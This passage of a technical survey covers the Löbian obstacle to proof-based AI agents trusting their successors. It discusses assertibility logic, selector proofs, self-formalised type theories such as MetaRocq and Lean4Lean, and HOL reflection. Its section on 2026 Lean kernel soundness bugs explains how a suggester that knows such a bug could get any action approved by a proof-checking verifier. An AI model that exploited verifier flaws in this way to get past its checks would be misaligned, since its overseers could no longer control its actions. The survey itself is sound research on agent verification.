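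Weaver proved that if S is sound, the extended system never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible. Consistency isn't enough. If S is PA plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent", the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and the agent could then justify anything. The designers therefore have to believe that S is sound, but they already needed that belief to switch on the original suggester–verifier agent.

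Delegation to a successor is harder, as Weaver explained in a 2014 interview with MIRI. Let B be the statement that the ship won't explode, and let Ast⁹(B) be B preceded by nine layers of "it is assertible that". A parent willing to act on Ast⁹(B) can build a successor that must prove Ast⁸(B) before acting. If the successor proves Ast⁸(B), then Ast⁸(B) is provable and therefore assertible, which is Ast⁹(B). The successor can in turn build an agent that must prove Ast⁷(B), and so on. Unlike the agents in the scheme of descending trust, these all use the same formal system, so later agents can prove as much mathematics as earlier ones. But each agent has a stricter standard for acting than the one before, until the last must prove B itself.

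To make the chain endless, Weaver replaces the nine with a constant κ₁ and adds the axioms κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1, and so on. No ordinary numbers satisfy all of these axioms, because counting down from a whole number eventually reaches zero. But ordinary numbers can satisfy any finite set of them, and a proof can use only finitely many, so no contradiction follows. Each agent can now approve the next, and all of them have effectively the same standard.

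The endless chain brings back the procrastination paradox, because Weaver's derivation allows every agent to leave the button to the next one. Weaver raised this worry in the interview and mentioned a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong that makes precise why only such nonstandard solutions seem possible. Weaver thought that "something essential is missing" from the way people had described the problem. Work on the logic has continued for its own sake. In *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness* (2025), Weaver adds predicates for truth and meaningfulness and proves the resulting system consistent.

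### Does arithmetic prove its own consistency after all?

Sergei Artemov denies that Gödel's theorem prevents PA from proving its own consistency. According to Artemov (2024), in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*, David Hilbert understood consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation: this derivation contains no contradiction, nor does this one, and so on. To prove a series, one gives a method that produces a proof of each member, and then one proof that the method always works. Artemov calls this a selector proof. If F(x) is the x-th statement and s is the method, PA has to prove

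for every x, s(x) is a proof of F(x).

The method for consistency starts with a derivation d and computes a bound n on the complexity of the formulas in d. PA can't define truth for all of its sentences, but for each n it can define truth for sentences of complexity up to n. With this definition, PA proves that every line of d is true. Since 0 = 1 isn't true, it isn't the last line of d. The method is mechanical, and PA can prove that it works for every d.

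One can accept this construction and still doubt the conclusion. Artemov (2026), in *Provability of Consistency*, argues that Gödel's sentence, "for every x, x is not a proof of a contradiction", is too strong. PA has models that contain infinitely large "numbers" besides the ordinary ones, and in such a model the sentence also covers those. On this view, the series expresses what Hilbert meant, and PA proves it.

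But by the same standard, PA could be said to prove other general statements about numbers that have no ordinary PA-proof. One is Goodstein's theorem, which Gadsby lists among the statements with a selector proof in PA.

The standard also admits some worthless proofs. Consider a method that first checks whether d is a derivation of 0 = 1. If d isn't one, the method writes out the check. If d is one, the method uses the contradiction to prove that d isn't. PA can prove that this always works, and PA with the added false axiom "PA is inconsistent" can prove the same about its own derivations. Artemov excludes such methods by requiring that the selector come from a sound informal argument. He replies to critics that logicians rely on the same kind of judgement when they reject Rosser's version of the consistency sentence. The reply is fair, but it means that the formal proof alone doesn't provide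 the assurance.

An agent's designers don't have to settle what "consistency" means. Artemov writes that the result removes a perceived logical barrier to self-verifying AI, and it shows that a system can certify each of its actual derivations. But Artemov also proves that selector proofs give PA no new theorems, so a parent that uses PA still can't prove that whatever its successor proves is true. It can prove every instance ("if p proves that a is good enough, then a is good enough"), and it can prove that it can prove every instance. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's requirement of coherent quantified belief concerns this situation, in which an agent can establish each case but can't draw the general conclusion. Like Bak's agents, the parent has to wait until it has the proof p before it can conclude that a is good enough.

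Designers could instead let the agent act on a selector proof as if it proved the general statement. Gadsby's main result implies that if a computer can check F(x) for each x, then a system T has a selector proof of F exactly when T proves "if T is consistent, then F(x) for every x". The agent would therefore in effect be assuming that T is consistent. For safety claims of the form "for every t, P(t)", where a computer can check each P(t), this assumption is enough to approve a successor that acts on ordinary T-proofs, which gives the agent one step of descending trust. It isn't enough to approve a copy of the agent, because the copy would also be assuming that T is consistent. Approving a copy would require a selector proof that T remains consistent when "T is consistent" is added as an axiom, and Kurahashi and Sinclaire noticed that there is none.

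### Logics of knowledge and belief

Philosophers and game theorists often describe agents by what they know and believe instead of what they can prove. The usual logics of knowledge write KX for "the agent knows X" and include the principle KX → KKX, which says that an agent who knows something knows that they know it. This is Löb's third condition with K in place of □. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, points out that these logics also meet the other two conditions, so Löb's theorem follows if the agent can consider sentences about its own knowledge. The logics also have the axiom KX → X, since nobody can know something false. This axiom and Löb's theorem together imply that the agent knows every sentence, including the false ones. The standard logics of belief have a similar problem.

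Ahrenbach offers two replacement logics, which differ in how they connect knowledge and belief. Both drop the third condition for knowledge and for belief, but keep the axiom KX → X and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. In the stronger logic, an agent that believes X cannot also believe that it doesn't know X. In the weaker one, it can believe this but cannot know it.

These two principles already cause trouble without the third condition. Let p be the sentence "the agent doesn't know p".

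1. If the agent knew p, then p would be true, and the agent wouldn't know p. So the agent doesn't know p.
2. That is what p says, so we have proved p.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows p. This contradicts step 1.

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published this paradox of the knower in 1960. Ahrenbach insists that a logic for human-like agents must allow such sentences, but they make both new logics inconsistent. Ahrenbach considers giving up the axiom KX → X, but then a parent couldn't rely on what its successor knows. It can't rely on the successor's beliefs either, because beliefs may be false. An agent that acts on formal proofs can't avoid the third condition anyway, since any system with enough arithmetic proves it about itself.

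| Proposal | What it keeps | What it gives up | Could a parent license a successor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bak's halting languages | Consistency and practical programming | With enough arithmetic, any proof of its own halting | No, it has to check each proof once the successor has found it |
| System U | An interpreter for all of its own programs | Consistency | Yes, but it could license a harmful one just as easily |
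| F-omega | Consistency and an interpreter for typed code | Types that mention values, and a way to turn every valid string into typed code | No, its types can't state that an action is safe |
| Willard's systems | An axiom of their own consistency | Total multiplication and ordinary proofs, or a successor for every number | Perhaps, if the safety claim needs very little arithmetic |
| Weaver's assertibility logic | Full arithmetic, and the same system for every agent | The step from "assertible" to "true", and excluded middle for assertibility | Yes, for a finite chain; an endless chain may procrastinate |
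| Artemov's selector proofs | PA as it is | The general statement that no proof leads to a contradiction | Not from ordinary proofs; one level down if it acts on selector proofs |
| Ahrenbach's logics | The principle that knowledge is true | Knowing that one knows, and believing that one believes | No, self-reference makes them inconsistent |

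## How far has type theory been made to describe itself?

The first task in MIRI's 2016 call was to implement a strongly typed language within itself. Type theorists were already working on this, mostly to give mathematics a better foundation or to make proof assistants more reliable. They have since used one major proof assistant to describe most of its own underlying language. But Löb's theorem shows that nobody can prove, inside such a language, that everything the language proves is true.

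### A small fragment

For simple types the task is easy. One defines the types, then contexts as lists of types, and then the terms for each context and type. With dependent types, all three have to be defined together. Altenkirch and Kaposi show this on a fragment that has only contexts and types:

1. The empty context • is a context.
2. If Γ is a context and A is a type in Γ, then (Γ, A) is a context.
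3. U is a type in every context.
4. If A is a type in Γ and B is a type in (Γ, A), then Π A B is a type in Γ.

Π A B is the type of functions that take an x of type A and return an element of B, where B may depend on x. Rule 2 uses types to build contexts, and rule 4 uses those contexts to build types. Agda accepts such definitions, which type theorists call inductive-inductive.

Terms make the definition much harder. Suppose that terms of type U are names of types, and add a rule that turns each such term a into the type El a that it names. Types now contain terms, so two types can be equal without looking the same. For example, let id be the function λx. x. Running id a gives a, so El (id a) and El a should be the same type, and every term of one should also be a term of the other. Type theories have a conversion rule for this:

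If Γ ⊢ A = B and Γ ⊢ t : A, then Γ ⊢ t : B.

If t is a term of type A, we may need to know whether A equals B to know whether t also has type B. That can depend on which terms are equal, and we are still defining the terms. So a single definition has to cover contexts, types, terms and equality.

Chapman's *Type Theory Should Eat Itself* (2009) defines type theory inside Agda by treating proofs of equality as one more kind of data. The constructors for these proofs cover the rules of computation, make equality reflexive, symmetric and transitive, and ensure that equal parts give equal wholes. A further constructor takes a term of type A and a proof that A equals B, and gives a term of type B. The definition needs no assumptions beyond plain Agda, and it allows only well-typed terms. But Altenkirch and Kaposi judged that it required too much boilerplate to be usable in practice.

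In *Outrageous but Meaningful Coincidences*, Conor McBride avoids much of this by defining the syntax together with its meaning in Agda, which lets him use Agda's own equality and substitution. The drawback is that the syntax is tied to one interpretation from the start.

### From raw syntax to actual types

Mike Shulman set a harder problem in *Homotopy Type Theory should eat itself* (2014). Homotopy type theory (HoTT) is a version of dependent type theory in which two things can be equal in several ways. Shulman wanted to start with raw syntax trees, which may be meaningless, then define when a tree is well typed and write a function that maps each well-typed tree to an actual type. The described theory would have n − 1 universes, and the function would interpret its types in the n-th universe of the outer theory.

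Someone asked why one would start from raw syntax trees, which may be nonsense, when Chapman's method rules out the nonsensical ones. Shulman replied that mathematicians write strings of symbols and that checking them is part of mathematics. Set theory can already describe its own formulas and prove that certain very large sets satisfy its axioms, so a rival foundation should be able to do something similar. A verifier that must read whatever its suggester sends also needs a method that starts from raw syntax.

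Shulman got stuck on substitution. A variable's type has to be adjusted whenever the context grows, so one can't interpret variables without knowing that the interpretation respects substitution. Proving this required also knowing that the interpretation respects one substitution followed by another, which Shulman recognised as the start of an infinite regress. In HoTT, one may have to prove an equation, then that two proofs of it agree, then that two proofs of that agreement agree, and so on.

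The regress doesn't arise if any two proofs of the same equation are equal, an assumption called uniqueness of identity proofs. In August 2014, *A Formalized Interpreter* presented an interpreter in Coq (now Rocq) for a very small dependent type theory under this assumption. HoTT contradicts the assumption, so the interpreter did not solve Shulman's original problem.

### Putting the equations into the data type

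Altenkirch and Kaposi's 2016 formalisation also assumes that all proofs of an equation are equal. It removes most of Chapman's boilerplate by using quotient inductive types, which are data types whose definitions can list equations as well as constructors. In the small fragment, one would declare that El (id a) and El a are equal. They would then be equal in the outer theory's ordinary sense, and that equality is already symmetric, transitive and respected by every function.

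With this method they described a theory with dependent functions and the types U and El. They interpreted every piece of its syntax as the corresponding construction in Agda, and also formalised a translation for proving general facts about how programs behave. It had long been clear that something like this should be possible in principle, and their contribution was carrying it out.

Agda didn't have quotient inductive types, so the formalization adds them as postulates. Agda would also have accepted some definitions that ignored the equations, so these had to be avoided by hand. The inner theory is too small to define its own syntax, since it has no numbers, data types or real universe (U is just an unspecified base type).

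The method also limits what programs can do with quoted terms. Every function on the syntax must treat equal terms alike. No function can count the symbols in a term, for example, because id a and a are equal but have different numbers of symbols. To store, send or measure proofs as text, an agent therefore also needs raw syntax.

### Transport hell

Another drawback of equations in the data type is that Agda's type checker doesn't apply them automatically. If t is a term of type A and p is a proof that A equals B, one still can't use t as a term of type B. One has to write `transport p t` instead.

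These transports accumulate. Two terms that are obviously equal on paper may have types that are only provably equal, so one can't state that the terms are equal without a transport. To prove the equation, one has to move transports past function applications and substitutions, combine them and cancel them. Xie and Bense write in *Formalizing Type Theory Through Transport Hell* that this normally takes many lemmas that are only about transport.

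Their remedy is a short list of operations for equations between terms of different types. The operations come from observational type theory, in which what it means for two things to be equal depends on their type. Xie and Bense tested the remedy by proving canonicity for a theory with dependent functions, Booleans and a universe. Canonicity is the property that every Boolean program without free variables equals true or false. Ambrus Kaposi and Loïc Pujet had formalised a proof in the same style in 2025, but Xie and Bense's is the first that can compute in a reasonable time whether a given term equals true or false.

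This is real progress on convenience, but Xie and Bense also had to add the operations to Agda as postulates with extra computation rules. The theory they describe is still much smaller than Agda. None of the formalisations that cover a whole proof assistant uses typed syntax.

### A checker for Coq, written in Coq

*Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) starts from raw syntax trees and defines typing as a separate relation. This is less elegant than Chapman's approach, but it avoids transports between types of terms and matches how Coq's kernel represents expressions.

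Coq's theory was very stable, but people had found about one critical bug a year in the code of its kernel. In one case the programmers had forgotten a substitution, which let a user prove a contradiction. Because of such bugs, Sozeau and colleagues wrote a new type checker in Coq and proved in Coq that it follows the formal typing rules. The checker covers Coq's core language except for the module system and one form of polymorphism.

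The proof has to assume as an axiom that simplifying a well-typed term always ends, a property called strong normalisation. The checker depends on this property because it decides whether El (id a) equals El a by simplifying both and comparing the results, and Coq accepts only functions that halt. Like the halting languages that Bak proposed, Coq can't prove its own strong normalisation unless it is inconsistent. Sozeau and colleagues therefore describe their result as a move from a trusted code base to a "trusted theory base". A user no longer has to trust thousands of lines of checker code, but still has to trust the theory.

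For weaker theories, normalisation can be proved rather than assumed. *Algorithmic Conversion with Surjective Pairing* (Liu and Weirich, 2026) proves in Rocq that simplification always ends for a smaller dependent type theory, and that a program can decide whether two terms of that theory are equal. Rocq is not strong enough to prove the same about itself.

In 2020, Sozeau and colleagues also assumed several less fundamental facts, such as that a program keeps its type as it runs. They had proved these by September 2025. *MetaRocq* (Tabareau, Winterhalter and colleagues, 2025) describes a library of about 250,000 lines, including 150,000 on Rocq's theory and 20,000 for the verified checker. The checker is now also complete, so it never rejects a term that the rules allow. A user has to read and trust about 1,000 lines of rules, compared with 18,000 lines for the ordinary checker.

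Two assumptions remain. One is normalisation, which the library uses only to show that the test for equal terms halts. The other concerns the guard condition, a check that Rocq applies to recursive functions to make sure they halt. MetaRocq takes this check as given and assumes it has certain properties, such as giving the same answer after variables are renamed. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from writing and verifying a program that performs the check, and the team is working on this.

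The project is active, and Rocq (2026) lists a June 2026 release that contains the checker. The checker still can't check all of Rocq's standard library because it lacks two features the library uses, one of which is eta-conversion, the rule that f equals λx. f x.

### Lean's checker in Lean

Mario Carneiro worked in the opposite order with Lean. He first wrote a checker, Lean4Lean, that handles the whole language, and then started to verify it. Carneiro (2026) reports in *Lean4Lean* that the checker can process all of Mathlib, Lean's large library of mathematics, in 59 minutes, compared with 45 for the official C++ kernel. It can also check its own source code.

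Carneiro couldn't assume normalisation, because it is false for Lean. Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand had found a well-typed Lean term whose simplification never ends. Lean4Lean instead uses a counter to limit how deeply its main functions can call each other, and stops with an error if the counter runs out. A limit of 1,000 is enough for all of Mathlib.

We need to know that any proof a verifier accepts is valid, but we don't need to know that the verifier always reaches an answer, because a suggester–verifier agent can take its default action when the counter runs out. Carneiro's approach therefore avoids the axiom that MetaRocq needs for its checker, although proving that Lean's theorems are true would still require a stronger system.

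The verification has moved quickly. In an abstract for a 2025 conference, Carneiro wrote that proofs about the large kernel functions had yet to properly begin. By the time the full paper appeared in 2026, Carneiro had verified the four central functions, which infer types, simplify terms and test whether terms are equal. But this verification still has gaps:

- It doesn't cover inductive types, the mechanism behind numbers, lists and most other data in Lean.
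- It doesn't cover the function that adds new definitions and theorems to Lean's library, and nobody can use the kernel without that function.
- It relies on conjectures about Lean's theory. The main one is unique typing, which states that if a term has two types, those types are equal.

In 2019, Carneiro believed he had proved unique typing on paper, but he later found an error. The proof sorted typing derivations into numbered levels. It relied on the claim that substituting a term from level j into one from level i gives a result at level max(i, j), but in general the result is only at level i + j. Carneiro still thinks unique typing holds.

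The same 2019 work argued that Lean is consistent if set theory is consistent with any finite number of strongly inaccessible cardinals added. That argument can be made without unique typing, so the error doesn't affect it. Nobody has formalised it yet, as Carneiro noted in a January 2026 talk.

The attempt to verify the code has already exposed a bug. Lean stored with each expression a 20-bit number showing which variables it might depend on. If an expression was so deep that this number didn't fit, Lean printed an error message but carried on with the value 0, which means that the expression depends on no variables. By nesting a harmless operation 2²⁴ times around a variable, one could make Lean treat the variable as a constant and derive that two different universes are equal. Carneiro found the bug by working out why he could not prove a lemma. Lean's developers changed the code so that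 the program crashes instead, but the lemma is still false as stated, and Lean4Lean has to assume it for now.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

In the summer of 2026, people using AI models found a series of further bugs in Lean's kernel. These were soundness bugs, which let someone prove a contradiction and therefore any theorem. An agent that used a kernel with such a bug as its verifier would accept any action from a suggester that knew about the bug.

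According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), Patrick Hulin found a bug in Lean in July with the help of the model GPT-5.6 Sol. It was relatively harmless, because an attacker needed to run a program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), released six days later, fixed a more serious bug that Ramana Kumar had found. The kernel failed to check some arguments of nested inductive types, which are data types such as trees that store their branches in a list. This bug could be exploited even when users followed the recommended procedure for checking proofs they don't trust. *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) fixed at least three more bugs in August.

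Lean users can guard against such bugs by also running an independent checker, such as nanoda, which is written in Rust. Nanoda did not have Kumar's bug. But the postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576 explains that Kumar's false proof also used an unrelated bug in nanoda, fixed only a week earlier, so the official kernel and an outdated nanoda both accepted it. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report.

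Lean4Lean had Kumar's bug too, because Carneiro had copied its treatment of inductive types from the official kernel. Carneiro had not verified this part. Finishing the proof therefore matters, since the unverified parts include code where attackers have found errors.

A complete proof would also need the right specification. *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) describes a bug that Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported using the company's internal models. The kernel's equality test sometimes fails to identify equal terms as equal. The kernel also cached pairs it had found equal and combined them, so if it had matched a with b and b with c, it would then match a with c, even if an earlier direct test had failed to match them. None of these positive answers was wrong, but an answer could now change during a run, and a crafted definition used this to prove a contradiction. Carneiro's specification for the equality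 test requires only that positive answers be correct, so it does not rule out this bug. Ruling it out would also require verifying the code that relied on the answers.

The same release fixed an error beneath the kernel, in the software that runs compiled Lean programs. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, one could overflow a counter in this software, corrupt the memory and use the corruption to produce a false proof. Lean4Lean runs on the same software, so a proof about its source code can't rule out such errors. MetaRocq's team has addressed part of this problem with a verified translation from Rocq programs to OCaml, though one still has to trust the OCaml compiler and runtime.

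### What each description assumes

| Work | What it describes | What the outer system adds or assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Chapman | A small dependent type theory | Agda's inductive-inductive definitions |
| *A Formalized Interpreter* | A very small dependent type theory | Coq, with all proofs of an equation equal |
| Altenkirch and Kaposi | Dependent functions and a base type | Quotient inductive types |
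| Xie and Bense | Dependent functions, Booleans and a universe | The operations of observational type theory |
| MetaRocq | Most of Rocq's core language | Strong normalisation, and a correct guard check |
| Lean4Lean | Lean, with proofs for part of the checker | Unique typing and related conjectures |

In every row, the outer system has something that the inner one lacks, but the reasons vary. Type theorists could in principle remove many of these differences by proving unique typing, verifying the guard check, or adding quotient inductive types to both theories.

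No amount of further work in Rocq, however, would prove normalisation for Rocq unless Rocq were inconsistent. The same is true of a language's complete interpretation of itself, because the language could use it to prove its own consistency. This is why Shulman asked for n universes to interpret a theory with n − 1. Each repetition of the construction requires another universe, just as each new successor uses up a level in the scheme of descending trust.

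Describing the syntax and the rules doesn't require an extra assumption. Peano arithmetic can do that for itself, and MetaRocq defines Rocq's terms and typing rules without assuming normalisation. The extra assumption is needed only to conclude that the rules never lead to a contradiction, or that what they prove is true.

### Compared with the 2016 call

MetaRocq provides most of what MIRI described as the first step, which is a type, defined within a language, whose elements are that language's programs. In MetaRocq, a program of type T is a syntax tree together with a derivation that the tree has type T. The library contains 6,000 lines on quotation and Löb's theorem, and Tabareau and colleagues list Gross as a project member affiliated with MIRI. Rocq also has the inductive types that Gross, Gallagher and Fallenstein's small language lacked.

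MIRI correctly expected the job to take several years, but it planned to hire one or two people, while Tabareau and colleagues list fifteen contributors. They built on a tool that Gregory Malecha started in 2014, two years before the call, and their stated aim was to make Rocq more trustworthy.

Agda, the language in MIRI's example, is further behind. Jesper Cockx leads Agda Core, an effort to write a core version of Agda in Agda, with a checker that produces evidence for each of its answers. The thesis *Termination Checking in Agda Core* adds a certified checker for a guard condition, the kind of check that MetaRocq still takes as given.

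A verified checker helps a parent agent show that its successor acts only when a proof exists, and this is now possible for a realistic checker rather than a sketch of one. But the checker's correctness theorem establishes only that a term has type S(a) according to the rules. Inferring S(a) from this still requires the missing reflection principle.

With the normalisation axiom, a parent using Rocq can prove that the theory MetaRocq describes is consistent, provided that no further axioms are added to that theory. For safety claims that a computer can check case by case, the parent could then in principle approve a successor that works without the axiom, but not an exact copy of itself. This is the same single step of descending trust that acting on selector proofs allows.

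## How was a usable trust principle built in higher-order logic?

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, Fallenstein and Kumar described a program that takes nearly any HOL sentence X and proves "if X is provable, then X", assuming that a certain very large set exists. They then developed this into a principle that a self-modifying system can rely on through successive updates, with no limit fixed in advance.

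Löb's theorem does not rule this out, because "provable" here means provable in inner HOL, the described copy of the logic, and only outer HOL has the assumption about large sets.

### HOL described inside HOL

Fallenstein and Kumar built on *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, in which Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had defined inner HOL. They modelled inner HOL on the prover HOL Light. HOL Light's rules differ from HOL4's, but one can translate between the two. The types and terms of inner HOL are trees. A term is a variable, a constant, one term applied to another, or a function λx. b. A list of rules determines which sentences inner HOL proves from given axioms and definitions.

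Kumar and colleagues also formalised HOL's interpretation in set theory, in which each type stands for a non-empty set and each term for an element of its type's set. A function type stands for the set of all functions from one set to another. The type of truth values stands for a fixed set with two elements, True and False. A sentence is a term of this type, so it stands for either True or False once its constants and variables have meanings.

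All this requires a universe of sets. Kumar and colleagues used an unspecified type, here called µ, with an unspecified relation "a is an element of x". When a theorem needed an axiom of set theory, they included the axiom in the theorem as an assumption about that relation, so the prover needed no new axioms. Harrison's earlier formalisation offered a choice between adding an axiom to the prover and working in a universe with no infinite sets.

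Kumar and colleagues separated the axiom of infinity, which says that an infinite set exists, from the other axioms because the others can be modeled in HOL without further assumptions. In this model, the sets are the natural numbers, and n is an element of m if the binary digit of m in position n is 1, counting from 0 on the right. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so it is the set whose elements are 0 and 2. Every number is a finite set, and every axiom holds except the axiom of infinity. They used this model to prove in HOL that HOL without its own axiom of infinity is consistent. Gödel's theorem rules out such a proof for the whole logic.

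By the soundness theorem, everything provable in inner HOL is true in all its models. Harrison had proved this theorem for the logic without definitions, and Kumar and colleagues extended it to the rules for defining new constants and types. Reflection requires this extension because HOL's basic logic contains so little that even the type of numbers has to be defined.

### From true in every model to true

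The soundness theorem alone does not give reflection. Suppose inner HOL proves the quotation of "for every t, 0 ≠ Suc t". The quoted sentence is then true in every model of inner HOL. But the "numbers" in a model are whatever sets the model supplies, and the original sentence is about the numbers of outer HOL. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore construct a particular model, which they call reflective, in which a quoted sentence is true if and only if the original sentence holds. The argument for any sentence φ is then short:

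1. Suppose inner HOL proves ⌜φ⌝.
2. By soundness, ⌜φ⌝ is true in every model.
3. So ⌜φ⌝ is true in the reflective model.
4. In that model, ⌜φ⌝ is true exactly when φ holds. So φ holds.

Most of their work went into constructing this model and proving that it has the property used in step 4.

The model relies on a function called `to_inner`, which sends each value in outer HOL to a set in µ that stands for it, which we can call the value's copy. For the type of numbers, `to_inner` matches the numbers one to one with the elements of some set in µ. It does not matter which set stands for which number, so Fallenstein and Kumar don't specify the matching. They pick one with Hilbert choice, a HOL operator that returns an arbitrary object with a given property if one exists.

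Truth values and functions need more care, because the meaning of their types is already fixed. The copy of "true" has to be the element True. The copy of a function f has to be the set-theoretic function that takes the copy of each x to the copy of f(x).

The type µ has no copy. Since µ contains the power set of each of its sets (the set of all that set's subsets), no set in µ can have as many elements as µ itself. The method therefore doesn't work for sentences that mention µ.

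### The certificate for Suc x

Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program that takes an expression and proves that its quotation has the right meaning. They call the resulting theorem a certificate. For Suc x, the successor of x, the certificate's conclusion is:

the meaning of ⌜Suc x⌝ = the copy of Suc x.

If x is 3, for example, the left side is the set that we get by looking up the meanings of the inner constant "Suc" and the inner variable "x" and applying one to the other. The right side is the copy of the number 4. The certificate has five kinds of assumption:

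- The relation on µ satisfies the axioms of set theory, and some basic conditions on the model hold.
- µ has room for a copy of the numbers.
- Inner HOL has a type called "num" and a constant called "Suc", with the same type as outside.
- The model interprets "num" as the set of all copies of numbers, and "Suc" as the copy of the successor function.
- The inner variable "x" stands for the copy of the outer x.

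The program works up the syntax tree from the leaves, which for Suc x are the constant Suc and the variable x. By assumption, each means the copy of its outer counterpart. To combine them, the program uses a general theorem that if one term means the copy of f and another means the copy of a, then the first applied to the second means the copy of f(a). This gives the certificate for Suc x.

Larger expressions take more steps of this kind, along with similar ones for λ-terms. The same steps work for whole sentences, since HOL treats "for every" as an ordinary constant that applies to a predicate. The copy of a sentence is True if the sentence holds and False otherwise, so its certificate is what step 4 of the argument needs.

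Nobody has to trust the program that produces the certificates, because HOL4's kernel checks every step.

### Building the reflective model

A certificate is of little use without a model that satisfies its assumptions. To build one, the user supplies the definitions the sentence depends on, and the program repeats them in inner HOL. The program then starts from a model of the basic logic, which Kumar and colleagues had shown to exist given the axioms of set theory, and changes it one definition at a time. When it reaches the definition of "Suc", for instance, it makes "Suc" mean the copy of the successor function.

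After each change, the program has to prove that the result is still a model, which means that the axioms introduced by the definition are true in it. These axioms are true in outer HOL, and the program can use certificates for them to show that their quotations are true in the model too. This would fail for an axiom that a user simply added to the prover, since it may be false, so Fallenstein and Kumar don't support added axioms.

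New types also have to fit inside µ. HOL defines every new type as part of an older one, so the new type fits if the older one does. If we trace the definitions back, we only have to assume that µ has room for the type of individuals, which is HOL's basic infinite type, and for any type variables in the sentence.

Type variables caused a difficulty. A single HOL constant, such as the function that gives the length of a list, can have instances at infinitely many types. The program handles only the finitely many instances that the sentence needs, but these must still be distinguished in the model, where the only way to tell types apart is by the sets that interpret them. If two types had the same set, the constant could not have a different meaning at each. Fallenstein and Kumar kept the sets distinct by having `to_inner` attach the name of the type to every copy.

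According to MIRI, this feature of HOL, called polymorphism, caused the most important of the difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious.

The program has about 1,800 lines of ML, the programming language of HOL4, and relies on about 1,000 lines of proof script about modified models. These counts exclude the description of HOL and the soundness proof.

### How large µ has to be

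At this point the theorems assume that some relation on µ satisfies a list of axioms. If Fallenstein and Kumar had made a mistake in the list, the assumption might be impossible to satisfy, and the theorems would be worthless. They therefore derived the axioms from an assumption that set theorists know well, namely that µ has the size of a strongly inaccessible cardinal. An infinite size κ is strongly inaccessible if it meets three conditions:

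- It is uncountable, meaning that it is larger than the set of natural numbers.
- It is regular: one cannot get a set of size κ by combining fewer than κ sets that are each smaller than κ.
- It is a strong limit: if a set is smaller than κ, so is its power set.

The set of natural numbers meets the last two conditions. Combining finitely many finite sets gives a finite set, and a finite set has only finitely many subsets, so neither method produces an infinite set from finite ones. Similarly, neither method produces a set as large as a strongly inaccessible cardinal from the smaller infinite sets below it.

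If µ is this large, its elements can be matched one to one with its subsets smaller than µ. Let "a is an element of x" mean that a belongs to the subset matched with x. Fallenstein and Kumar proved in HOL4 that some relation on such a µ satisfies all the axioms, including infinity. They note that a model of HOL needs less than this and leave the exact requirement for later work.

HOL cannot prove that any type is this large, so the condition remains in the final theorem as an assumption.

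### A reflection principle that works once

Fallenstein and Kumar state their examples with a predicate Safe t v, which can be any relation between two numbers. For the sentence "for every t, Safe t 0", their program proves:

If µ is strongly inaccessible and larger than the type of individuals, and inner HOL proves ⌜for every t, Safe t 0⌝, then Safe t 0 holds for every t.

The program can prove such a theorem even for a false sentence. Let Safe t v mean that v is not t + 1. Then "for every t, Safe t 1" is false, because it fails when t is 0. The theorem for this sentence is still correct, and it implies that if µ is large enough, inner HOL does not prove the sentence and is therefore consistent, since an inconsistent system proves everything.

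A parent that does not know its successor's choices needs a principle that covers every case at once. In the derivation of the Löbian obstacle, the missing line was "for every a: □S(a) → S(a)". Fallenstein and Kumar supply a theorem of this form:

For every v, if inner HOL proves ⌜for every t, Safe t v⌝, then for every t, Safe t v.

It has the same assumption about µ. The quotation contains the numeral for the value of v, which a function called `quote` produces. For example, if v is 1, `quote` returns the term Suc 0.

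This is enough for a parent to trust a successor's proofs in ordinary HOL. But the successor cannot use the same principle to trust its own successor, because it is not allowed to assume in its proofs that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists.

The sentence φ can include the assumption of strong inaccessibility if the assumption is about a second type variable, ν, instead of µ. If φ were "if µ is strongly inaccessible, then ψ", µ would need room for a copy of itself, and the program would produce a theorem with the impossible assumption that µ is smaller than µ. With ν, inner HOL may assume that ν is strongly inaccessible, but outer HOL has to assume that both ν and µ are, and that µ is larger. With n + 1 such sizes, each larger than the last, outer HOL can trust proofs that assume n of them, so this is again descending trust, with large cardinals as the levels.

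Allen and colleagues had described a reflection rule with a similar restriction for the prover Nuprl in 1990. The rule lets one accept a sentence after showing that it is provable. Each use of the rule has a numbered level, and the proof shown to exist may use the rule only at lower levels.

### Leaving the level open

Fallenstein had found a way around fixed levels in 2012, while working on a toy problem. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (Fallenstein, 2012) describes a game against an opponent called Professor Quirrell. The player starts with a score of one. In each round, Quirrell shows the player a program, and the player can stop and keep the score, double it, or self-destruct and lose everything. If the player doubles, the program just shown makes the choice in the next round. Whenever possible, Quirrell picks programs that will lead to self-destruction. The player should therefore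 double only if the program shown will never self-destruct and will apply the same test before it doubles.

Descending trust would not let such a player accept a copy of itself. Fallenstein's alternative was to add a new constant, K, to Peano arithmetic (PA) without fixing which number it stands for. The first proof contained an error, so Fallenstein posted a corrected version, *How to cheat Löb’s theorem* (Fallenstein, 2012). In it, the system has an extra axiom for each sentence C:

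If K > 0 and this system proves C, then C′,

where C′ is C with K − 1 in place of K. Fallenstein called this the parametric polymorphism trick, because a single text can be read at many levels, much as a polymorphic function works at many types.

Now consider a program that doubles only if it finds a proof that the program it has been shown is safe for K steps. It can accept a copy of itself by the following argument:

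1. If the program accepts p, the system proves "p is safe for K steps".
2. By the axiom, if K > 0, then p is safe for K − 1 steps.
3. The program never self-destructs, and everything it accepts is safe for K − 1 steps. So the program is safe for K steps.

Line 3 is exactly what the program would have to prove before accepting its copy. If K is 0, there are no steps, so there is nothing to prove.

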